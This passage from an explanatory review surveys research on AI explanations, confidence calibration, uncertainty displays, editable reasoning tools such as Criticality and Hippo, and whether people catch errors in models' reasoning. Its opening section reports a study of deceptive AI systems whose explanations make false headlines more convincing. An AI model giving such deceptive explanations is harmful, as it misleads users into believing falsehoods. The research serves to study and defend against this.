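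In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, making each over 40% stronger. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected.

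Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as they are for fake news. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, so a deceptive explanation could change their ratings more than an honest one could. The researchers had not registered the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations in advance, so it deserves less weight than the effect of adding an explanation.

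The result on logic is more relevant to separate fields. To prepare the experiment, the researchers broke every explanation into premises, inferences and a conclusion, and judged whether the conclusion followed. When it didn't, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower, with no clear effect for true headlines. Readers saw only the prose, so some of them evidently noticed bad inferences without help. A field for inferences might help more people notice them, but it wouldn't reveal that a valid argument starts from a false premise.

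The 2024 version includes a second set of statements, drawn from trivia, and mislabels the one it prints as an example, "The black box in a plane is black". The researchers classed this statement as true, and classed as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that crash investigators can find it. Real flight recorders are orange. The mistake doesn't affect the headline results, but people who had taken the arguments apart and checked each explanation for truth missed it.

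### Calibration

An explanation might mislead less if the system also stated how likely it was to be wrong. The uncertainty field is meant to provide this, but it works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers marked 80% confident, 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The same test applies to confidence stated in words. On the US intelligence scale, between 55% and 80% of the judgements that analysts call "likely" should turn out to be true.

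A single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated. If the system is 80% confident that the firm should buy the van and the purchase goes badly, this may be one of the 20 in 100 such answers that a calibrated system would get wrong.

Researchers often summarise calibration as an expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a system states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, then states 60% confidence in each of another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the error is 12.5 points.

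Confidence figures need to be calibrated, but they also need to discriminate, which means being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a reader decide which answers to check. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

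Language models are often bad at stating their confidence in words or numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of the explanation. An uncertainty field that always shows a value near 94% is well-formed but gives the reader almost no information.

### The confidence that readers infer

Models may contain better information about their own reliability than their explanations convey. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability it gives to each option, which users don't normally see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the estimates of 301 readers, who saw a question, an answer and its explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be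 right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

With ordinary explanations, the readers did little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out most of the useful information in those probabilities. The readers' calibration was also worse than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because the readers were too confident.

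In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied in length, from over 60 words to just the phrase and the answer. Readers' confidence followed the phrases, as it should, but it also rose with length. The long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements). A structured record with seven full fields is longer than a paragraph, so readers might trust it more because of its length alone.

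The researchers then estimated the effect of a system that chose its phrase to match its internal probability. They kept only the ratings where the phrase and the probability happened to agree, rather than testing such a system with readers. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Readers' own answers were no more accurate, though. The researchers asked readers of the multiple-choice questions to answer for themselves, using only the explanation and what they already knew. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. Better information about the model's uncertainty helped them see that an answer might be wrong, but they had no better answer to replace it with. Someone buying a van is in a stronger position because they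 can ring a dealer and ask what four-year-old vans sell for.

### Doubt in words and in numbers

The way a system words its doubt also affects how readers respond. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people were less confident in it and less inclined to agree with it.

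*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that doubt expressed in the first person reduced reliance on the model when it was wrong. This is more useful than a general loss of trust, which would also make people reject good answers. Impersonal wording ("there is an uncertainty, but...") worked less well. Many structured records would use impersonal wording by default, because a table entry tends to describe the uncertainty without saying who is unsure.

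Numbers can also help. In an earlier experiment by Marusich and three colleagues, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. The 2026 experiment on narratives drew its cases, which described students and earners, from this earlier work. With similar material, then, a measure of uncertainty improved decisions but a written explanation did not. The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the earlier predictions came from a conventional statistical classifier rather than a language model.

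### Which premise is doubtful

In these experiments, each answer came with one expression of doubt. That may be enough for a prediction of pass or fail, but an explanation with several premises needs more. Suppose the advice to buy the van holds only if the dealer honours the price, the service plan covers the maintenance and the van resells for at least $10,800. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is the product of their separate chances. Two very different records can then give the same overall figure:

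| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer honours the price | 99% | 90% |
| The plan covers the maintenance | 99% | 90% |
| The van resells for at least $10,800 | 74% | 90% |
| **All three hold** | **73%** | **73%** |

If the firm gets a guaranteed resale price, the overall figure rises to 98% in record A but only to 81% in record B. A reader who sees only "73% confident" can't tell whether the phone call is worth making. The missing loan doesn't affect the figure in either record, because the figure covers only the listed items.

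It seems to follow that each entry should have its own uncertainty figure. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a similar design with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions using fixed answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a single figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

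Of the displays in these studies, the diagram is closest to a structured record, because it separates the steps and includes counter-arguments. But people who used it checked the answer less against outside sources, doing fewer web searches and following fewer links than people who saw no uncertainty information. Both the diagram and the single figure lowered people's confidence in their own answers without increasing their agreement with the model. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

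The drop in outside checking matters because the figures in the diagram came from the model itself. The researchers adjusted them with a published method, but they did not select answers for the quality of the figures, and they note that such estimates often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. A reader who consults the figures and skips the search is relying on the model's own estimate of whether it is right. People may have searched less because the diagram felt like a check that someone had already made, or because it took up the time they would have spent searching.

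Highlighting individual words, by contrast, made people agree with the model more. This is worrying because the highlights showed the model's confidence in its choice of words. That confidence can be low in a true sentence where "often" and "usually" would both fit, and high throughout a false one.

The displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in layout, so the results can't show how much the level of detail mattered. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this reflects real systems, where each level needs its own method. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that readers will use separate figures to decide what to look up. *U-Lens* (2026) treats using uncertainty information as a separate task, and studies how an interface can help people find the uncertain parts of a long answer, judge them and respond.

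## Criticality, a decision tool with editable assumptions and evidence

The people in those experiments could accept or reject an answer, but they couldn't change the reasoning behind it. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a decision tool whose users can. A user uploads a report and asks for help with a decision, and a language model writes out the reasoning one field at a time. The user can correct each field before the model writes the next. The fields cover most of what the van record held, including assumptions, inferences and rival options. The tool has no stance disclosure, and it shows doubt mainly as coloured ratings on the other entries.

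### Interviews with five professionals

The design was based on interviews with five people who make or recommend business decisions in banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance. They had an average of 14 years of experience, and all had used chatbots in the previous year. Three complained of slow exchanges before a chatbot understood what they wanted. Three wanted to see the assumptions and alternatives that chatbots leave unstated. One of them asked about a range of 34–42%: "how did that number come to exist? Is it hallucinating?"

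The researchers then showed them mock-ups that divided the reasoning into the parts of the Paul-Elder framework, which is used to teach critical thinking. All five preferred this to the reasoning they had seen in chatbots. One said it covered "all the important aspects, making sure we don't have any blindspots or biases". The interviews didn't test that belief, and fixed headings can guarantee only the format of the reasoning. Another participant was more wary: "I love the structure, but how do I know it's not making this up?"

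### Eight elements and nine standards

Paul and Elder divide reasoning into eight elements and judge each by nine standards. Chang and colleagues chose their framework over Toulmin's because his has no standards for grading quality. Criticality generates the elements in a set order, shown here with entries for the van:

| Step | Element | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose | Get the use of a van for four years at the lowest cost |
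| 2 | Question at issue | Is it cheaper to buy or to lease? |
| 3 | Assumptions | The van will resell for $12,000 |
| 4 | Points of view | The owner, who pays, and the driver, who needs a reliable van |
| 5 | Concepts | Total cost over four years |
| 6 | Decision matrix | Buying and leasing, scored on cost and risk |
| 7 | Inferences | On these figures, buying saves $1,200 |
| 8 | Implications | The firm bears the loss if second-hand prices fall |

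The framework's own sixth element is data or evidence. Criticality puts the matrix in that position and attaches evidence to the other entries instead.

The user approves each element before the model moves on, which catches misunderstandings early. As one of the professionals put it, "Solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem." The approved entries go into the prompt for the next element, so they can influence the recommendation, unlike an explanation written afterwards. A mistake that the user approves at step 1 can influence it too.

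For each assumption, point of view, inference and implication, the system searches the uploaded report for relevant passages and sorts them into five levels: strong support, weak support, neutral, weak contradiction and strong contradiction. A small bar chart shows how the passages are distributed across these levels, and clicking a passage opens the report at that place.

The labels are a little misleading. The internal categories are "explicit" and "implicit", which the designers changed to "strong" and "weak" for clarity. But a passage can be explicit and still be poor evidence. If a dealer's brochure states that a van will sell for $12,000 after four years, the system would presumably label this strong support, although the dealer has an obvious reason to say it.

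Each element also has nine small icons, one for each standard: clarity, accuracy, precision, relevance, depth, breadth, logic, significance and fairness. Green means the content meets the standard, yellow marks a minor issue and red marks a major one. Hovering over an icon shows a specific suggestion.

### One assumption, followed to the recommendation

Chang and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented computer science student, Marcus, who is choosing a career. He uploads the World Economic Forum's 290-page *Future of Jobs Report*, which draws on more than 1,000 employers. The system restates his goal and marks it with a red icon for precision. He presses "auto-fix", and the system proposes adding "technology roles emphasizing leadership, continual learning". He accepts, and the icon turns green.

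At step 3, the model lists its assumptions. One is that a person can master technical skills within a certain time. The system has found a passage that weakly contradicts this, so the assumption appears faded and switched off. Marcus opens the passage, a chart in the report. He decides that the assumption should reflect his own situation instead of the report's, so he switches it back on. The model will now use it to write the later elements. If he had left it off, the system would not have passed it on.

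At step 6, the matrix compares careers on criteria taken from the earlier elements. One criterion, how quickly a person can acquire the skills, probably comes from the assumption, though the scenario doesn't trace the connection. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a display in which clicking any step highlights its dependencies, which would show whether the criterion comes from the assumption. A career in AI and machine learning scores low on this criterion. Marcus opens the score and finds that contradictory evidence lowered it.

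Each score combines the user's preferences, the quality of the reasoning and the balance of the evidence. The user gives every criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each option. Suppose the matrix compares two careers, with invented scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Weight | AI and machine learning | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
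| Demand from employers | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Pay | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Speed of acquiring the skills | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **132** | **124** |

If *w* is the weight on speed, AI leads cybersecurity by 28 − 5*w*, so cybersecurity overtakes it when Marcus raises that weight from 4 to 6. He can see this immediately by moving a slider. The last step is arithmetic, so the same scores and weights always give the same ranking.

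But suppose the score of 3 would have been a 6 without the contradictory evidence. AI would then lead by 28 − 2*w* and win at every weight up to 10. Marcus had already decided at step 3 that the report's evidence on this point didn't apply to him. If that evidence still lowers the score at step 6, he has to notice and correct it again. The slider is the wrong tool for that, since it sets how much speed matters to him, not whether the evidence applies to his case.

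The score also combines a judgement with confidence in that judgement, which US intelligence analysts must keep separate. A 3 could mean that the skills take a long time to learn, or that the evidence about them conflicts. Users have to open the breakdown behind the cell to see the two separately.

### Assumptions that the report doesn't support

Criticality switches off assumptions that have too little support, as well as those the report contradicts. The first test is odd, because assumptions lack sufficient evidence by definition. It keeps doubtful claims out of the later steps, but the argument may still need them. The advice on the van, for example, needs some resale price. If the $12,000 is switched off, the model must either use another figure without listing it or ignore resale, which amounts to assuming that the van will be worthless. Directive 203's rule, which is to keep the assumption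 in view and explain what follows if it is wrong, seems better here.

The rule is riskier because the evidence comes only from the uploaded report. Suppose the firm uploads the dealer's brochure, and the model's assumptions include the one that reverses the advice, "the firm will have to borrow the purchase price". A brochure is unlikely to mention how the firm will pay, so the system would find no support and fade the entry out. The user could switch it back on, as Marcus did, but someone who trusts the default would miss the most important assumption in the record.

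In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants said that when they checked a model's reasoning on their own, they searched the web and compared the steps with what they already knew. Criticality makes it quick to check whether the report contains a claim, but users still have to find out whether the report is right and covers what the decision needs.

### A model that marks its own corrections

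Language models write the elements and produce the quality ratings. The researchers guided the scoring in the matrix by giving the model examples from the five professionals, who had each spent about ten minutes rating samples of AI reasoning. The scores are therefore tied to a small amount of human judgement.

The auto-fix button makes the arrangement circular, because the system finds a fault in an entry, writes the correction, then rates the corrected entry and turns the icon green. In the scenario, Marcus's goal was too imprecise, and the correction added an interest in leadership that he had not mentioned. This made the goal more precise, but didn't show that it was still his. Marcus agreed with the addition, but a hurried user might agree with any reasonable phrase that removed the red icon.

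*Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that analyses the logic of a writer's text as they work. Its language model was 87% accurate in judging whether arguments were valid. A full Criticality record has 72 ratings, nine for each of eight elements. If these were wrong as often as that model's judgements, about nine would mislead the user. The tasks and systems differ, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows how a fairly accurate rater can leave several wrong colours on a record, and the user cannot tell from the colours which ones are wrong.

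Accuracy and breadth are also harder to judge than clarity, because readers can't assess them from an entry's text alone, yet all three get the same small icon.

### Back to prose

After the last element, Criticality writes an executive summary, which Chang and colleagues describe as "a concise argumentative narrative". The summary recommends the highest-scoring options, gives the reasons and sets out the trade-offs. Highlighted words link back to the elements and to passages in the report.

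The professionals had asked for this. One wanted "a clear, defendable takeaway" to show to a vice president, and another wanted a summary with links to the evidence so they could defend a decision to the team. Both requests are sensible, but the colleagues who receive the summary haven't approved any of the steps, and they first see a fluent case for one option. They are in much the same position as readers of narrative explanations, except that they can click through to the evidence.

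A summary can also lose caveats, as the public White Paper on Iraqi weapons did. Someone advising Marcus would want to know that he overruled the report on how fast people learn technical skills. The design guidelines say that a summary should show key assumptions and trade-offs, but because a language model writes the text, a reader can't be sure it will mention his override.

Links to evidence seem to make people feel better prepared to defend a conclusion. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) tested a data analysis tool that links each insight to its supporting data and generates a story from them. Its users reported significantly stronger support for revisiting their reasoning, exploring alternatives and defending their conclusions. One said they felt more confident because they "had pulled in evidence from different places, not just one metric". These are self-reports, and someone with a well-documented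 but wrong conclusion might feel the same way.

### The comparison with ChatGPT 5 Pro

Chang and colleagues asked 13 people to make two decisions based on documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, then a state-of-the-art reasoning model, in an ordinary chat interface. Participants wrote a rationale for each decision, and raters who didn't know which system they had used gave better marks to the rationales written with Criticality. Participants could also steer and repair the reasoning while it was under way, and often preferred Criticality.

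The blind rating is a strength, because participants and developers can both be biased towards a new tool. The paper's claim that people made "higher-quality decisions" is based on these ratings, but the raters judged the written case for each decision. The quality of a decision can differ from the quality of the written case for it, as happened in the original van record. Criticality might also help people write good rationales simply because it gives them a summary that already lays out the trade-offs.

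The two systems differed in many ways at once. Criticality had separate fields, approvals, evidence links, ratings, a matrix and a summary, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Precise links to the report may have mattered most. In the paper's example, ChatGPT's citations pointed to the report as a whole, which is little use when the report is 290 pages long. The study had 13 participants, and the paper itself presents it as a source of qualitative insights.

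The comparison also does not show whether users would catch a mistake in the record. Testing that requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are.

### Deliberate friction

Approving eight elements takes effort. Chang and colleagues argue for "positive friction", a deliberate slowdown that should keep users thinking without reducing efficiency too much. They cite research in which time pressure made people depend more on AI and engage less deeply.

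Some independent evidence supports this. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a system that looks for flaws in a person's own argument by having a model analyse how the decision might have gone differently. When people predicted house prices, the system reduced over-reliance more than conventional AI advice did, but it demanded more mental effort and seemed to suit people who already knew AI well.

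Four of the five professionals preferred direct recommendations to questions, and one said that a concrete next step "saves time". None wanted provocations, which are short critiques meant to make the reader think again. They called such styles "confrontational" and "unhelpfully vague". Yet *It makes you think* (2025) reports that provocations help restore critical thinking when people do knowledge work with AI, so the professionals may have turned down something that would have helped them. Users of *Critical Inker* found its display of the full argument "complex", while its chatbot, which asked questions instead, sometimes raised points they thought they had already dealt with.

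Criticality is meant to satisfy both sides, which makes it a bit contradictory. It stops at every element so that the user will think, but its auto-fix button lets the user skip that thinking. A user could press auto-fix on each red icon, tick each element and reach the summary without opening any passage.

### Editing a model's reasoning as a tree

Criticality has a model write new text for its fields, whereas *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the chain of thought that a reasoning model has already written. Its prototype, Hippo, uses GPT-4o to divide the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into a tree of topics and subtopics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any node. Hippo then puts the revised text where DeepSeek-R1's thinking would normally go, and the model writes its answer from there.

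An early version stopped at every node for the user's approval, and people quickly lost patience. The final version stops only where GPT-4o judges that the user could settle something, such as a travel budget. It also skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones, because repetition annoyed people. Criticality could frustrate its users too, because although it makes fewer stops, all of them are compulsory.

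Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 people, who asked for advice on two everyday dilemmas. One was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money, and the other was whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each person used Hippo for one dilemma and a baseline system for the other. The baseline showed the same kind of reasoning as ordinary text, which people could also edit. This was a good choice, because it meant that Hippo couldn't win merely by allowing edits. Participants answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

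| Statement | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| The layout made the logic easy to follow | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my potential decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I gained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
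| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I was cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| I could see myself using this for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

The tree seems to have made the reasoning easier to follow and control. The gain in confidence is less certain, because with nine results, one that close to the threshold could easily arise by chance. The unclear results don't mean that Hippo made no difference, since a study of 16 people would miss all but fairly large effects.

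Encouragingly, people reported feeling more aware of assumptions, but the study didn't test whether they could name them or had missed any. It also couldn't measure whether people decided better, because dilemmas like these have no agreed answers.

Participants rarely changed anything unless Hippo paused to prompt them. In the baseline, only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Another left the reasoning alone because it "made a lot of sense". Eleven of the 16 had said beforehand that they rarely or never read a model's reasoning. An edit button therefore does little by itself. Prompts get people to engage, but the choice of prompts matters a great deal because an assumption that GPT-4o doesn't flag will probably go unquestioned.

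Working on the reasoning also affected participants' caution in opposite ways. Seven read Hippo's final answer more cautiously than the baseline's, seven read it less cautiously, and two reported no change. One of the less cautious participants explained that after so much work on the reasoning, they trusted the response to match their feedback, but a response can match feedback and still be wrong. Another participant told Hippo that their friend had "toxic traits" and tended to "gaslight a little". The answer included advice for when the friend gaslights, and the participant was delighted. Hippo had used one side's account of a quarrel as a premise, and the friend might have described it differently.

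## Finding errors in reasoning steps that are shown

To test whether people would catch mistakes in reasoning like Criticality's or Hippo's, researchers plant errors or pick answers they know are wrong, then check who notices.

School mathematics suits such experiments because each problem has one right answer and contains every fact needed to check a solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 US undergraduates ten solutions to word problems written for schoolchildren. The students marked each solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, had to name the step that contained the error.

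### One solution in four formats

In one of the problems, a bathroom floor has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the task is to find its area in square feet. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, first put tags around the parts of each solution. There were separate tags for facts from the problem ("10 tiles"), reasoning steps, formulas, calculations ("10 × 6 = 60"), variables and the final answer, as well as a hidden tag for the faulty step. The fact tags mark premises, and the tags for steps and calculations mark inferences. A model then combined the tagged text with fixed page designs to produce four versions:

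- **Plain text** gave the problem, the steps in paragraphs and the answer.
- **Highlighted steps** kept the wording but showed one step at a time.
- **Pseudo-code** turned each step into a line resembling a computer program, beside a panel that tracked the variables.
- **The graph** drew each quantity as a box, with arrows for the operations that connect them.

Each student saw only one format, chosen at random. All four formats came from the same tagged solution, so the reasoning should not have varied between them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a later experiment with planted errors, used a different prompt for each format. It states that differences in length and wording may partly reflect the prompts.

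The errors came from an existing dataset with nine kinds of error: wrong arithmetic, a miscount, a wrong number taken from the problem, a contradiction, a missing step, an invented fact, a wrong unit conversion, a wrong operation and a confused formula. In the bathroom example, a solution that skipped the conversion to feet would give 60 × 120 = 7,200 "square feet". A careful reader can notice the missing step because the units change from inches to feet without explanation, whereas nothing in the van record showed that the loan was missing.

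| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because every student saw one correct solution and nine faulty ones. A student who marked all ten "incorrect" without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

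The averages still show that students missed fewer errors with the graph. With plain text, the average student judged 7.35 of the ten solutions correctly. Only one solution was correct, so students caught between 71% and 82% of the nine faulty ones, depending on how they judged the correct one. With the graph, the same calculation gives between 84% and 95%. But a format that only made students more suspicious would also lead them to catch more errors.

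Locating the faulty step is a better test, because a student can suspect an error without knowing where it is. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would find the faulty one only 14% to 25% of the time. It is unclear whether the percentages in the second column refer to all the faulty solutions or only to those that a student had marked incorrect, but students did better with the graph in either case. This may be partly because a separate step is easier to name than a sentence in a paragraph.

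Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that an even split would have required 18 problems, with one correct solution for each kind of error, which would have tired the students. They could instead have given each student five correct solutions and five faulty ones, and rotated the kinds of error between students. The imbalance matters because it is usually reversed in practice, where a good model gets most such problems right and a reader has to stay alert for the rare wrong answer.

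The statistics also contain mistakes. The paper reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for locating errors and for time. Three sets of measurements would almost never agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful, because the follow-up comparisons found no significant difference in time between any two formats. The follow-up comparisons for locating errors include a U statistic of 300.8, which is impossible because U must be a whole number or end in .5.

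The comparisons between plain text and the graph look more reliable. The paper reports p = 0.003 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for locating errors, after correction for multiple comparisons. Highlighted steps and pseudo-code beat plain text by narrower margins, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. I trust the direction of these results more than their exact size.

### What came with the structure

The three new formats changed much more than the layout of the reasoning. They all had four features that plain text lacked: the problem kept in view beside the solution, a summary of the problem's key quantities, a separate colour for each variable, and playback buttons.

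Most of the improvement seems to have come with these shared features. Highlighted steps, which are still sentences, raised accuracy by 7.1 points over plain text and success at locating errors by 13.2. The graph added a further 5.0 and 5.9 points, but those differences could be due to chance. A summary and some colour might therefore achieve much of what the graph did, but testing this would require adding the features to plain text one at a time.

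The summary matters because students could check the solution against it. If a solution used 12 tiles instead of 10, the student could see the right number in the nearby summary. The researchers had planted the errors in the solution, so the summary of the problem was presumably right. In ordinary use, a model that misreads the problem may well repeat the misreading in its summary.

The researchers also analysed each of the nine kinds of error separately and found no significant difference between formats for any of them, including missing steps. They conclude that the benefits apply across different kinds of error. The data neither support nor contradict that conclusion, because each student saw each kind of error only once, which leaves about 31 judgements per kind in each format. The experiment would probably have missed even a 12-point improvement in detecting missing steps with the graph,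 since the standard error of that difference would be about 10 points.

The students were also much better at mathematics than the children for whom the problems were written, so they could solve the bathroom problem themselves and compare answers. The researchers argue that checking differs from solving, as reviewing code differs from writing it. That is a fair distinction, but a reader who could not solve a problem would probably find it harder to check the solution.

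*Reasoning Consensus*, which tested longer material, suggests that graphs may speed readers up more than they improve accuracy. In its study, 18 students looked for the central step behind an answer and for the step where two rival answers diverged. They succeeded 82% of the time with a graph merged from twelve model-written solutions, 82% with the twelve solutions and a tally of votes, and 79% with a transcript of a debate between models. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph, 5.1 with the solutions and 4.4 with the debate.

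The graph in that study also shows how many of the twelve solutions contain each step. This count can mislead, because models can share a mistake. One question asked whether Alice was related to Bob under a tax rule covering "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Eight of the twelve solutions wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer. *Reasoning Consensus* describes such support as "corroboration, not verification", and adding a label with those words to the display might be useful.

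Some studies measure only how well people think they understand. Users of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns long reasoning into interactive diagrams, felt more confident that they could follow the model, which is encouraging if they actually could. *Graphionale* (2026), which describes an experiment with 204 people, treats it as an open question whether graphs help users find problems or just inflate their trust.

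### Mistakes that nobody planted

A planted error may be easier to find than one a good model makes by itself. The user study in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used real mistakes by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same collection of school problems. Each of the 80 participants, recruited online, checked two right answers and two wrong ones, so marking every answer "incorrect" would have scored 50%.

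About half the participants read ordinary step-by-step solutions. The others saw steps divided into labelled parts, including a goal, premises and a partial result. In this format, each step repeats whatever a reader needs to check it, and its premises refer to earlier steps. A reader who finds a mistake in a step can comment on it, and the model then keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.

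This is close to a structured record. On a seven-point scale, people rated it 6.09 for ease of use and 5.83 for usefulness, compared with 5.69 and 5.43 for ordinary steps. Both differences were statistically significant on one-sided tests, but trust hardly differed between the two formats.

But they did not catch more errors. They judged 62% of the answers correctly with the labelled steps and 68% with ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 13 of the 37 people with labelled steps recognised at least one of their two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 others. Among those who recognised one, comments led to a corrected answer in 36% of cases with labelled steps and 60% with ordinary steps, but this difference was also not significant. The study is too small to show that the labels did harm. The result is still poor for a format designed to help people verify answers,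 and it shows that ratings of usefulness can differ greatly from performance.

Length may explain part of it, since the labelled solutions were about three times as long and a reader has to get through the repeated context. A reader may also have less reason to go back to the question when a step looks complete by itself.

The two experiments differ in almost everything besides their use of graphs or labels, so they don't establish that graphs work and labels don't. Zhou and colleagues tested students in classrooms, who met an error in nearly every solution and could learn to expect one. The online participants saw fluent answers from a model that solves about 95% of these problems, and half of the answers they saw were right. The errors in the other half were ones the model still makes despite its high accuracy. The online experiment is closer to everyday use, so its low detection rate should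 worry designers more than the 73.5% rate for plain text in the classroom.

### When the format affects the answer

Fields that make errors easier to find could still do harm if they lead the model to make more of them. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared accuracy with the labelled format and with ordinary steps on 1,319 problems:

| Model | Labelled steps | Ordinary steps |
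|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 48.7% | 36.7% |

The larger models did no worse, and the smallest gained 12 points. The labels may have helped the smallest model by making it state a goal and its premises before calculating. It may instead have benefited from writing three times as much text, which lets a model do more computation before it answers.

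These problems are easy for a large model, though, and results on harder ones are worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports tests in which models had to answer difficult mathematics problems in JSON, a common data format with named fields. Accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28.0 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 36.2 for Haiku, a small Anthropic model. XML, which uses tags, caused similar losses, so JSON's punctuation is probably not the cause.

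Scores seem to depend on how much the format requires. GPT-4o-mini lost little or nothing in OpenAI's JSON mode, which doesn't enforce a schema. With a long list of required fields in the prompt, it scored 34%, 26 points lower than with free reasoning. When it had to compress its reasoning into a few structured parameters, it scored 10%. A record with seven compulsory fields is closer to the demanding end of this range.

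These models are no longer current. According to *The Format Tax* (2026), recent closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, no longer seem to have the problem, but most combinations of open model, task and format still show a loss.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss in accuracy. A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, or can enforce it with software that blocks any next word or symbol that would break the schema. *The Format Tax* attributes the loss mainly to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three models. Asking for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one model and 25.3 for another. The results vary so much between models that neither explanation may hold in general, so a developer would do best to measure accuracy with and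 without enforcement on the model they plan to use.

The most promising remedy is to let the model reason freely first and fill in the fields afterwards. *The Format Tax* finds that this recovers most of the lost accuracy. However, the model then writes the record after the answer, and this order gives readers the most reason to doubt the record.

Moving reasoning into fields can also change it. *Reasoning Consensus* uses a separate model to extract labelled steps from free text. People who compared 90 extracted steps with the original text judged 64% fully grounded in it, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported. A reader who finds an error in an extracted step needs the original text to be sure whether the error came from the model that wrote the reasoning or the one that extracted it.

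### Software that flags suspicious steps

Reading every step is impractical when a model writes a hundred of them. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that searches a chain of thought for errors and shows the reader where to look.

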